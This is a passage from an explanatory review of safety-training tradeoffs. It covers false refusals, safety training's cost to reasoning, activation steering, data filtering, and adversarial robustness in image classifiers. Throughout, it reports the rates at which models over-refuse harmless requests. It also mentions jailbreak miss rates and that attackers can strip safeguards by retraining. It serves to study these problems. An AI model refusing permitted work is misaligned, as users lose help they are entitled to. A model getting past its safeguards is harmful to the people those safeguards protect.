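| Reasons, then stock refusal | 40% | 3% |
| One of 15 varied refusals, then reasons | 45% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 56% | 3% |
| Reasons only | 29% | 4% |
| Reasons that name the particular harm | 20% | 4.5% |

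Leaving out the stock refusal cut false refusals by more than half. Naming the particular harm reduced them further, for example by saying that counterfeiting money is illegal rather than that "this kind of behavior" is illegal. The polite opening raised false refusals almost as much as the stock refusal, although it contains no refusal. Fixed openings themselves seem to be a problem, perhaps because the model can easily learn to produce them whenever a risky word appears.

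Misses, the harmful requests that the model answered, rose slightly, so part of the improvement may come from a higher threshold for refusing. But the estimated separation between harmful and harmless requests also rose, from about 1.8 with the usual answers to 2.5 with reasons that name the harm. In another model, Mistral-7B, the same change cut false refusals from 51% to 17% and raised misses from 0.5% to 7%. Its separation stayed at about 2.5, so most of the change appears to come from a higher threshold, though the estimate is uncertain because it depends on so few misses.

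Rewording takes almost no computation, but the model still wrongly refuses roughly one in five of these difficult prompts. When Kim and Kim combined rewording with SCANS, which adjusts Llama's internal activity while it answers, false refusals fell from 20% to 16%, with misses at 5%.

### Deciding before reasoning

Reasoning models can refuse fewer harmful requests when they write out their reasoning than when they answer directly. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, observed this in several small open models and designed a training method, PreSafe, to make the decision come first. It works as follows:

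1. A safer model, such as the same one with its reasoning switched off, responds to many requests, and the researchers record which ones it refuses.
2. They train a small classifier to predict these decisions.
3. They train the reasoning model so that its internal state, before any reasoning begins, predicts the classifier's judgment. The model also learns to refuse harmful requests directly and to reason normally about harmless ones.

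PreSafe uses its classifier and other added parts only during training, so it adds no computation per answer. It also largely preserved scores on reasoning tests. The researchers compared it with two earlier training methods on six models, using 500 harmless requests from a general collection of instructions and a standard set of harmful ones. The ranges below cover the six models, and the separation is calculated for each model from its two error rates.

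| Training | False refusals | Misses | Estimated separation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None added | 4.0–16.8% | 26.0–67.0% | 0.9–1.8 |
| SafeChain | 1.0–11.0% | 48.4–61.2% | 1.0–2.3 |
| R2D | 37.2–71.8% | 1.5–16.3% | 1.3–1.9 |
| PreSafe | 7.0–13.8% | 2.9–7.1% | 2.6–3.2 |

R2D prevented most misses mainly by making the models refuse far more requests, both harmful and harmless. PreSafe reached similarly low miss rates with far fewer false refusals, because the models became much better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Still, four of the six models refused more harmless requests after PreSafe training than before it. The harmless requests were ordinary instructions, not prompts designed to look dangerous, so a false refusal rate of around 10% would be a serious problem in a product. On a harder set of jailbreaks, models trained with PreSafe still missed 14% to 25%.

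### Giving a safe partial answer

Some requests don't reveal whether the user means harm, so making a model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones can't solve the problem. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) give the example of a technical question about the battery and current needed to ignite a pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's o3, which was trained to refuse harmful requests, answered in full. When the researchers reworded the question to sound slightly more suspicious, o3 refused, although they were asking for the same information.

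For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the aim of the training from judging the user's intent to judging the answer. The model learns to choose among a full answer, a general answer without dangerous detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage, each answer receives the reward

r = h × s,

where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. A detailed but clearly dangerous answer has s = 0 and earns nothing. A flat refusal is safe but earns little because h is low. If a safe general answer has h = 0.6 and s = 1, it earns 0.6 and is the better choice.

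OpenAI's revised policy is one response to the problem of the thief and the car owner who ask the same question. It allows the model to describe in broad terms how car thieves work, whoever is asking, but not to give detailed instructions.

To isolate the effect, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in whether they were trained to refuse or trained with the new method. Human reviewers compared their answers to 2,000 real prompts related to illegal behavior. They rated 90% of the answers from the model trained with the new method as safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse. They also found the new method's answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. On prompts about biological risks, 15% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or serious harm, compared with 43% of o3's, though these two models also differ in many other ways.

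Yuan and colleagues report helpfulness scores instead of a false refusal rate, so the number of remaining false refusals is unknown. The new training increased helpfulness only slightly on clearly harmless prompts. In response to the pyrotechnics question, GPT-5 pointed to safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers, but it withheld the figures, which a licensed fireworks technician would still have to get elsewhere.

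Whether partial answers reduce false refusals depends on whether one counts them as refusals. The training method in *UpSafe°C* produced outright refusals on 30% of difficult harmless prompts, compared with 40% for ordinary safety training. But it also produced more partial refusals (10% compared with 1%), so the total hardly changed. Partial refusals were typically about 2,200 characters long, compared with 48 for outright refusals, so many users may have received something useful.

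## Does safety training weaken a model's other abilities?

Safety training can weaken a model's other abilities, and in some reasoning models it has cut scores on math and science tests by half or more. The loss depends heavily on the training text and on what else the training includes. Methods published in 2026 avoid much of it, but some cause the model to answer more harmful requests or refuse more harmless ones.

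### The alignment tax in earlier models

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic found that simple methods, such as showing a model examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, did not reduce the performance of large models. OpenAI used a stronger method, training on human ratings, for its InstructGPT models, which were Leike's example of a negative alignment tax. In 2022 it reported that this training had lowered their scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Its researchers greatly reduced the losses by mixing in more training on the pre-training text, and raters liked the resulting answers just as much.

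Later that year, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that similar training lowered small models' scores on many tests, while models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths) did as well as before or better. The loss seemed likely to fade as models grew. The question arose again with reasoning models, because developers teach them to reason at length late in training, and safety training can come afterward.

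### A thousand refusals

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much ability reasoning models lose in safety training. They started with s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model made by adding reasoning to a general Qwen model. They trained it on 1,000 harmful requests with safe answers, going through the set five times.

Researchers compared safety training on two kinds of refusal. Direct refusals always begin with the same line of reasoning, "I should not answer this question!" Reasoned refusals, taken from a collection called SafeChain, first work through the particular request at length. The researchers then asked each model 1,000 new harmful questions and tested its reasoning on competition math (AIME), graduate-level science (GPQA) and a broader set of math problems (MATH500).

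| Model | AIME | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With direct refusals added | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With reasoned refusals added | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on direct refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. Training on reasoned refusals lowered accuracy by 7 points and only halved the harmful answers. AIME has 30 questions, so small differences in its scores may be due to chance. On MATH500, however, the model trained on direct refusals solved 244 problems, down from 458.

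Safety training took about 10 minutes on eight processors for direct refusals and 15 for reasoned ones, so nearly all of its downside was lost ability. Each stage of training partly undid the one before it, since the earlier reasoning training had raised the share of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%.

Results were similar for two other reasoning models built on the same Qwen model. Training on direct refusals lowered each model's GPQA score by about 15 points. With reasoned refusals, the score of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell by only 1 point, or two questions out of 198, but its rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. The other model, LIMO, lost 8 points and became no safer, as its rate of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

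### Why an earlier study found no loss

A few weeks earlier, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had reported in *SafeChain* that training a model on refusals that include reasoning left its reasoning ability largely intact. They had a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answer 50,000 requests five times each. They kept the roughly 40,000 requests for which a safety classifier approved all five answers, and chose one answer to each at random. For comparison, they collected answers to the same requests from GPT-3.5, which does not write out its reasoning first.

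The researchers trained two smaller DeepSeek models on each set. In the table, the average covers three math tests and three coding tests, including LiveCodeBench. Misses are unsafe answers to StrongReject, a set of plainly harmful requests.

| Model and training | Average on six tests | LiveCodeBench | Misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B, none added | 53.6% | 39.3% | 63.6% |
| 7B, SafeChain | 58.2% | 39.6% | 46.6% |
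| 7B, answers by GPT-3.5 | 52.3% | 14.5% | 4.8% |
| 8B, none added | 48.5% | 40.4% | 53.4% |
| 8B, SafeChain | 54.3% | 40.5% | 37.7% |
| 8B, answers by GPT-3.5 | 42.3% | 17.4% | 1.9% |

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Jiang and colleagues trained DeepSeek models on text written by another DeepSeek model, and the model that lost only 1 point in the later experiment also came from DeepSeek. Huang and colleagues suggest that training on text that resembles a model's own output does less damage. In both papers, though, the answers that made misses rare also reduced the models' other abilities the most.

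### Why unfamiliar text does more damage

Training on an example makes each word piece in it more probable. If the model already gives the next piece a probability of p, the training pushes up that piece's score with a force proportional to

1 − p.

During training, a token that the model predicted with 95% probability produces an error signal of 0.05, while one it predicted with 5% probability produces a signal of 0.95, which is 19 times as large. Unfamiliar text therefore changes the model's weights more. The model also uses many of those weights for math and coding, and training only on refusals doesn't penalize damage to those abilities. OpenAI added such a penalty when training InstructGPT by mixing in pre-training text. Direct refusals may do further harm by teaching the model to stop reasoning after one line.

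In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by making the safety examples more familiar to the model. They had the model rewrite each example's reasoning and answer in its own words, then trained it on the result. If a rewritten passage was too long or commented on the rewriting task, they used the original.

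The researchers applied the method to direct refusals and to two other safety datasets, STAR-1 and R1-ACT. The reasoning score is the average accuracy on four tests, and the miss rate is the average share of unsafe answers on three tests.

| Model and examples | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten | Misses, original text | Misses, rewritten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B, direct refusals | 18.5% | 48.7% | 0.5% | 3.7% |
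| 7B, STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| 7B, R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 32B, direct refusals | 47.0% | 60.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |

Before any safety training, the 7B model scored 57.8% on reasoning and missed 61.7% of harmful requests. The 32B model scored 68.4% and missed 72.4%. Measured against these baselines, rewriting the direct refusals recovered about three quarters of the smaller model's lost accuracy and three fifths of the larger one's. In one comparison, however, the safe share fell from 99.5% to 96.3%, so misses rose sevenfold, from 0.5% to 3.7%. Xie and colleagues describe the safety of the rewritten versions as comparable, but the increase matters to a developer who needs failures to be rare.

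The researchers also varied the amount of unfamiliar text. As they increased the number of unaltered direct refusals from 100 to 600, reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%, and the model's answers to math problems grew less similar to its earlier ones. With the number of examples fixed at 600, accuracy rose from 29.0% when none were rewritten to 66.4% when all were. Both experiments seem to include a test with 600 unaltered examples, but accuracy was 16.4% in one and 29.0% in the other, so differences of ten points or so may not mean much, though the overall trends are far larger.

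This is good evidence that the text of the examples matters, but familiarity may not be the only reason. Rewriting a direct refusal also replaces a fixed line with more varied reasoning. Rewriting helped much less with STAR-1, whose examples already contain varied reasoning, and left the model nearly 14 points below its original score. The remaining loss must have another cause, perhaps that the training included no other tasks.

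Xie and colleagues avoided the loss by freezing the 7B model and training a small set of added weights on the rewritten refusals. Reasoning accuracy was 59.2%, slightly above the original model's, and misses fell to 1.3%. It is unclear how much of this comes from the rewriting. For the comparison without rewriting, the paper lists exactly the same results on the three safety tests as for the original model, so either that training had no effect on them or the reported results are wrong.

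### The first examples do most of the work

Models seem to learn most of their refusal behavior from very few examples. Training on ten direct refusals cut the 7B model's miss rate from 61.7% to 10.7%, and training on 1,000 cut it to 0.5%. The further 21-fold cut therefore took 100 times as many examples. If the trend between these two points were a power law, each tenfold cut in the miss rate would take about 30 times the data.

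The extra examples take little effort to write and little compute to train on, but the experiment with 100 to 600 of them suggests that they cause much of the damage to reasoning. STAR-1 reached a miss rate of 1.8% with ten examples and gained almost nothing from 990 more, but with only ten it refused about 70% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. The side effects of later reductions in the miss rate therefore vary a great deal with the examples used.

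Xie and colleagues think so few examples are enough because the model already knows how to recognize harmful requests and training only activates this knowledge. An experiment by Jiang and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. They made the 7B DeepSeek model skip its reasoning, without any further training, and its misses on StrongReject fell from 63.6% to 0.3%. This suggests that reasoning training had mostly covered up the earlier refusal behavior instead of erasing it, although skipping reasoning on every request would give up its benefits.

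### Training with rewards

If unfamiliar text causes most of the safety tax, reinforcement learning should weaken a model's other abilities less, because the model learns from its own answers. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning in *SAVeR²*. To protect these abilities further, they also mixed math, coding and general questions into the safety training and corrected each safety update that would have weakened reasoning.

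The correction works as follows. Let s be the change to the connections that safety training calls for at some step, and r the change that would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, their product s · r is negative, and the method replaces s with

s′ = s − (s · r / |r|²) r.

This removes only the part of s that opposes r. For example, if a model has two connections, with s = (3, −1) and r = (0, 1), the product is −1 and the corrected change is (3, 0). The first connection still gets its full safety update, and the second no longer moves in the direction that harms reasoning.

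The method rewards the model for reasoning about whether the request is safe, avoiding harmful content, giving an answer that agrees with its reasoning, and offering useful advice. GPT-4o does the grading. In the table, the safety figure is the average of eight scores, some of which cover only the written reasoning, and the general ability figure is the average of five tests of math, coding and knowledge.

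| Size of DeepSeek model | Safety before | Safety after | General ability before | General ability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 31.0% | 82.7% | 45.9% | 47.4% |
| 7 billion | 44.0% | 92.8% | 65.5% | 64.8% |
| 14 billion | 60.8% | 94.3% | 73.4% | 73.8% |

The paper reports a starting safety average of 65.8% for the largest of these models, but that model's eight scores average 60.8%. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, the 7B model's failure rate fell from 46.8% to 1.6%. These results are much better than those of Huang and colleagues, although the averages hide some losses. For example, the 7B model's score on LiveCodeBench fell from 39.8% to 33.7%.

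The correction to the updates explains only a small part of the success. Without it, the 7B model scored 90.6% on MATH500 instead of 93.1%, and 32.5% on LiveCodeBench instead of 33.7%. Two standard forms of reinforcement learning that rewarded only safety lowered general ability by 3 to 4 points. So even simple reward training reduced ability far less than training on direct refusals had in other models, as the unfamiliar-text explanation predicts.

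Sun and colleagues prove that their correction removes the conflict, but only to a first approximation. A step of size η can still reduce reasoning ability by an amount proportional to η², and these losses can add up over many steps. The proof also covers only the reasoning ability measured by the chosen training questions, so it gives no guarantee for skills those questions leave out.

After training, the 7B model with the safety scores above also refused 47.7% of a set of difficult harmless prompts, up from 4.7%. Adding harmless examples brought this down to 22.3% but raised its miss rate on WildJailbreak from 1.6% to 4.4%. Reward training also takes more computing per example, because the model has to write several answers and another model has to grade them. Training DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, took 1,024 processors. Its score for safe answers and reasoning rose from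 47.1% to 78.4%, while its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

### Steering a model as it answers

Developers can also change a model's behavior without training it. In activation steering, they compare the model's internal activity on examples of wanted and unwanted behavior and compute the difference, a list of numbers called a steering vector. They add this vector to the model's activity each time it answers, and can make the vector stronger or weaker.

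In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) derived how safety increases and helpfulness decreases as the steering vector gets stronger. They assume that the vector reliably separates wanted from unwanted answers. Under this assumption, stronger steering steadily shifts probability from unwanted to wanted answers, and the gain in safety is proportional to the vector's strength, r, when r is close to zero.

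For an unrelated question, such as one about medical genetics, the vector points in an essentially random direction. It may make a wrong answer more or less likely relative to the right one. If it multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by e^x or e^(−x) with equal chance, the average multiplier is

(e^x + e^(−x)) / 2 ≈ 1 + x²/2.

The effects on ability that are proportional to the strength of the steering cancel, leaving a loss proportional to the square of the strength. Doubling the strength therefore doubles the gain in safety but quadruples the loss of ability, so the trade-off is good when steering is weak and becomes poor as it gets stronger.

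The formulas also give an idea of what very low miss rates would cost. Let m₀ be the miss rate and h₀ the share of ordinary questions the model answers correctly without steering. If the bounds in the paper held exactly, and leaving out a factor that loosens the one on helpfulness, the rates with steering would be

m = 1 / [1 + ((1 − m₀)/m₀) e^(2ar)] and h = h₀ / [h₀ + (1 − h₀)(1 + b²r²/2)],

where a and b measure how strongly the vector affects safety and other answers. Fitting their curves to tests of Llama 2 13B, Wolf and colleagues found values of 0.5 to 3 for a and 0.33 to 0.66 for b. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, a model that starts with 50% misses and 80% correct answers would change as follows:

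| Misses | Steering strength | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 80% |
| 10% | 1.1 | 78% |
| 1% | 2.3 | 71% |
| 0.1% | 3.5 | 62% |
| 0.01% | 4.6 | 52% |
| 1 in a million | 6.9 | 36% |

Each tenfold cut in misses requires the same increase in strength, so the required strength grows with the logarithm of 1/m. The loss of ability at first grows with the square of that logarithm, which is faster than a constant loss for each tenfold cut but much slower than a power law. After the first reduction to 10%, each further tenfold cut lowers accuracy by 7 to 9 points.

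These figures are only illustrative because they extend the formulas far beyond what the experiments tested. If the vector pointed the wrong way for some harmful requests, stronger steering would not stop the model from answering them, so the miss rate would level off above zero. The tests do support the general shape of the curves. Steering Llama 2 changed how often it complied with harmful requests and agreed with racist statements, roughly as predicted, and its scores on knowledge questions and coding fell slowly at first and then faster.

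Wolf and colleagues expect ordinary training to preserve abilities better than steering does. Training makes many small changes and can take several goals into account, so its effect on other skills need not be random. Steering has the advantage that a developer can adjust it or turn it off at any time.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

All of these methods try to control a model that has already learned dangerous material. Data filtering is meant to prevent the model from learning it. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* took about a day and a half to run on 80 processors, which added less than 1% to the computing needed to train a model with 6.9 billion parameters.

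That share should shrink for larger models, because training on a document takes more compute as the model grows, while checking the document takes the same amount. With the same filter and data, the share would be about a tenth as large for a model ten times the size. However, the filter has to run before training, so correcting a mistake in it can mean training the model again.

The filtered models lost little or nothing in general ability. Their average scores on four general tests ranged from 55.5% to 57.9%, compared with 56.1% for the unfiltered model. On multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats, accuracy fell from 43% to between 34% and 37%. When the models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, it fell from 36% to about 25%, the level of guessing. The strictest filter removed about 8% of documents, many of them probably harmless,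 and the model may have lost abilities that standard tests don't measure.

Filtering was also harder to undo than safety training. Attackers who have a copy of a model can usually remove safeguards added after pre-training with a few hundred steps of retraining. The filtered models' protection lasted through 10,000 steps on 300 million word pieces of relevant biology text. That attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, so the protection depends partly on how hard it is for attackers to get good training text.

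A more precise filter can remove more of the unwanted knowledge for the same loss elsewhere. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When whole documents were filtered, the equivalent figure was only about 1/30. The model with word-level filtering scored near chance on two medical exams. Its performance was slightly lower in biology, a related subject, with no visible loss elsewhere.

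When the researchers deliberately added errors to the filter's labels, even a small increase in errors made it much less effective. A developer can compensate by lowering the threshold to remove more text, but this weakens the model in all areas. Larger models recover better because they can learn the wanted subjects from the remaining text.

In this experiment, a model's ignorance of medicine did not make it harder to control. After the same refusal training, the model with word-level filtering refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary requests, probably because it only had to tell familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones. It was worse at telling one medical field from another, so a developer could not easily get it to refuse questions about infectious diseases while answering questions about the brain.

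Filtering cannot stop a model from using information that someone gives it. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage with the answer. A model that can search the web could find such passages itself. Circuit breaking, a form of later training that disrupts the model's internal activity on dangerous subjects, blocked these answers. But no combination of defenses tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tests an alternative that gathers the unwanted knowledge in one part of the network so the developer can remove it. The researchers expect that a model treated this way could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

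Filtering training data also doesn't seem to remove general tendencies, such as writing insults or trying to comply with harmful requests. *Deep Ignorance* cites two studies in which models that had seen less toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak after safety training. Its explanation is that filtering works better on technical knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small share of documents, than on tendencies, which don't depend on particular facts.

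If filtered material also has good uses, a developer may be able to restore access to it for trusted users. *Deep Ignorance* suggests giving those users' models access to a database of the missing knowledge. The work on word-level filtering suggests retraining a copy of the filtered model on the missing text and offering it only to approved users. Researchers who need the knowledge would lose less, but the developer would have to verify who they are and protect a second, more dangerous model.

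## What does resistance to worst-case inputs cost in accuracy, data and model size?

Refusal training and data filtering work on requests and documents that a developer has already collected, but an attacker can choose an input the developer has never seen. A system that still behaves correctly on such inputs is called adversarially robust. Researchers have studied the tradeoffs of robustness most precisely in image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories such as dogs and trucks. Robust classifiers usually make more mistakes on ordinary pictures, need more training data and take far more computing to train. Even the best ones fail on about a quarter of attacked pictures in the most common test.

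### Changes too small to notice

That test uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small color photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255, and the attacker may change each number by up to 8, which people barely notice. Photographs altered in this way are called adversarial examples. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, trained an ordinary network that classified 93.8% of the test photographs correctly when they were unaltered and none of them correctly under attack.

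A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of pictures it classifies correctly no matter which allowed change an attacker makes. Each picture has up to 17^3072 allowed variants, too many to check, so researchers estimate robust accuracy by running strong attacks. A better attack may later show that the true figure is lower than the estimate.

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over pictures x with labels y,

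E[L(x, y)],

where L measures how wrong the classifier is. Robustness requires a low value of

E[max L(x + δ, y)],

where the maximum is over every change δ that the attacker may make. Suppose a classifier errs on one in 10^100 variants of every picture. Random noise would never reveal the problem, and the error rate averaged over variants would be practically zero, but so would the robust accuracy. The attacker doesn't have to stumble on the bad variant by repeated tries, because the network's own gradients indicate which way to change each number.

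In adversarial training, the developer uses the same attack to train the network. For each batch of training pictures, the program nudges every pixel value in the direction that raises the loss, repeats this about ten times while staying within the limit, and then trains the network on the altered pictures with their original labels. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that such a training step takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Later methods have reduced the extra computation, but adversarial training has other drawbacks.

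### One reliable feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a case in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each input belongs to one of two classes, +1 or −1. One feature equals the class 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of the other features is only weakly related to the class. It follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an average slightly above zero for one class and slightly below zero for the other.

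Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each averaging 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other. A single one predicts the class correctly only 51% of the time. Their combined average is right 99.9% of the time because the noise mostly cancels, so an ordinary classifier will rely on it. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can turn each average of 0.03 into −0.03, which makes the classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. The same shift can't flip the reliable feature, which is always 1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

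A mixture of the two strategies doesn't escape the problem. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if the reliable feature is right with probability p and a classifier errs on at most a share δ of ordinary inputs, then

robust accuracy ≤ δ × p/(1 − p).

If the reliable feature is right on 95% of inputs (p = 95%), a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%. An attacked input whose reliable feature is right looks exactly like an ordinary input from the other class whose reliable feature is wrong. Ordinary inputs of that kind make up 5% of the total, so a classifier that errs on only 1% of all inputs can get at most a fifth of these wrong. It must therefore follow the weak features on at least four fifths of them. It makes the same choice on the matching attacked inputs, where the weak features are misleading. Those make up 95% of attacked inputs, and the classifier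 gets at most a fifth of them right, which is 19% of the total.

A classifier with 96% ordinary accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99.9% can have at most 1.9%. The two kinds of accuracy don't conflict up to 95%, the accuracy of the reliable feature. Above that, each tenfold cut in ordinary errors also cuts the highest possible robust accuracy tenfold. More training data doesn't help, because the conflict comes from the data distribution itself. The theorem doesn't establish how closely photographs resemble this example.

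### Choosing a point on the trade-off

In practice developers can decide how much ordinary accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into two parts:

robust error = ordinary error + boundary error.

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie close enough to the dividing line between classes for an attacker to push them across. Their training method, TRADES, minimizes the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the largest change in the network's output that an attacker can cause. A heavier penalty pushes the dividing line further from the training pictures. On CIFAR-10, its weight had this effect on a mid-sized network:

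| Weight of the penalty | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As the weight increased, each added point of robust accuracy came with a larger loss of ordinary accuracy. The loss was about a quarter of a point between weights of 0.1 and 1, and nine tenths of a point between 1 and 5. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, robust accuracy rose from 91.1% to 95.7% while ordinary accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 99.2%. Zhang and colleagues suggest the loss was smaller because classifying digits is an easier task.

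### The cost in data

Robustness can require more data even when a robust and accurate classifier exists. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes that form overlapping clouds of points, each point with d coordinates. They set the noise so that a single training example is enough for 99% ordinary accuracy. Resisting an attacker who can shift every coordinate by ε takes about

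ε²√d

examples, leaving out a constant and a logarithmic factor. With much fewer, no learning method does better than a coin toss under attack. An input with 100 times as many coordinates therefore needs about ten times as many examples.

The difference comes from how small mistakes add up. A classifier learned from one example is slightly wrong about every coordinate. On ordinary inputs these mistakes point in random directions and largely cancel, but an attacker can push each coordinate in whichever direction does harm, so the mistakes accumulate.

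The extra data isn't always necessary. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose coordinates are all either 1 or −1. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer value removes a small attack, so one training example is enough again. Digits in MNIST are nearly black and white, and adding a rounding step to a network made it almost as robust to moderate attacks as the best networks then known. Rounding doesn't work this way for color photographs. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network correctly classified nearly all the attacked training images but only 47% of the attacked test images.

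### Is the loss of accuracy avoidable?

Yang and colleagues argued that real image datasets don't require a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. They measured the distance between pictures from different classes as the largest difference in any one pixel value. In CIFAR-10, any two training pictures from different classes are at least 54 apart, while the attacker can change each pixel value by at most 8. In a dataset of house numbers, the smallest distance between classes was 24 after the researchers excluded three bad examples out of about 73,000.

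If the classes are more than 2r apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate against any change of up to r by assigning each picture to the class with the nearest member. A change of up to r leaves a picture within r of its own class and more than r from every other, so the assignment stays the same. By contrast, the two classes in Tsipras and colleagues' example overlap. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between accuracy and resistance to worst-case inputs comes from current training methods.

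The measurements by Yang and colleagues are weaker evidence than they look, because a sample from the constructed example would pass the same test even though the theorem fully applies to it. With 10,000 weak features, two inputs from opposite classes almost always differ by more than 3 in some feature, which is 25 times the gap needed against an attacker who can shift each feature by 0.06. Distances within a finite collection show that a robust classifier exists for the pictures in it, but not that one exists for all possible photographs of cats and dogs, or that training could find it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured datasets and not the full range of pictures the datasets were drawn from.

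Robust networks also seem to be less accurate than they could be with better training. Yang and colleagues found that they do much worse on new pictures than on their training pictures. Dropout, a standard remedy that randomly switches off units during training, narrowed this gap. It raised a TRADES network's ordinary accuracy on the house numbers from 92% to 94% and its robust accuracy from 54% to 62%.

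*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) gives another reason to expect that a classifier can be both accurate and robust, which is that people are. They classify accurately and hardly notice an attacker's changes to an input. The paper attributes models' loss of accuracy to limited data, and shows that even correctly labeled extra examples can make a model less accurate.

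Suppose the right answer always equals the first of two inputs, and a model predicts it as a weighted sum of both. With no data, the model sets both weights to zero. It is then trained on the example (1, 1), whose correct answer is 1, and chooses the smallest weights that fit, ½ and ½. The first weight is now closer to its correct value of 1, but the second has moved away from its correct value of 0. If the second input's variance is more than three times the first's, the average error goes up. Adversarial training adds many examples near the training pictures, and fitting them can similarly increase error on other inputs.

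The remedy they tested uses unlabeled pictures. An ordinary network labels them, and adversarial training then uses both these and the original pictures, which keeps the robust network close to the ordinary one on realistic inputs. With 500,000 unlabeled pictures, the results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
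| Adversarial, with unlabeled pictures | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with unlabeled pictures | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra pictures improved accuracy on both ordinary and worst-case inputs. They cut the loss in ordinary accuracy from adversarial training from 7.9 points to 3.4, measured against an ordinary network trained without them. An ordinary network trained with the same extra pictures reached 96.4%, which is 4.6 points above the adversarially trained network. Raghunathan and colleagues also proved that the method removes the loss completely, but only for models that are weighted sums, with noise-free labels and unlimited unlabeled data.

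Unlabeled data helps because an attack succeeds by changing the classifier's output, and a developer can train the classifier to keep its output stable without knowing the right label. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) proved that in a setting like that of Schmidt and colleagues, enough unlabeled data makes robust learning almost as easy as ordinary learning.

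Evidence is mixed on whether more data always narrows the accuracy gap between robust and ordinary models. Raghunathan and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the loss of ordinary accuracy shrank as they added labeled images. Tsipras and colleagues had earlier found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when images were few and reduced it when they were plentiful. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that more data can widen the gap in some settings. More data can therefore considerably reduce the accuracy lost to robustness, but no result guarantees that enough data would eliminate the loss for photographs.

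### The cost in model size

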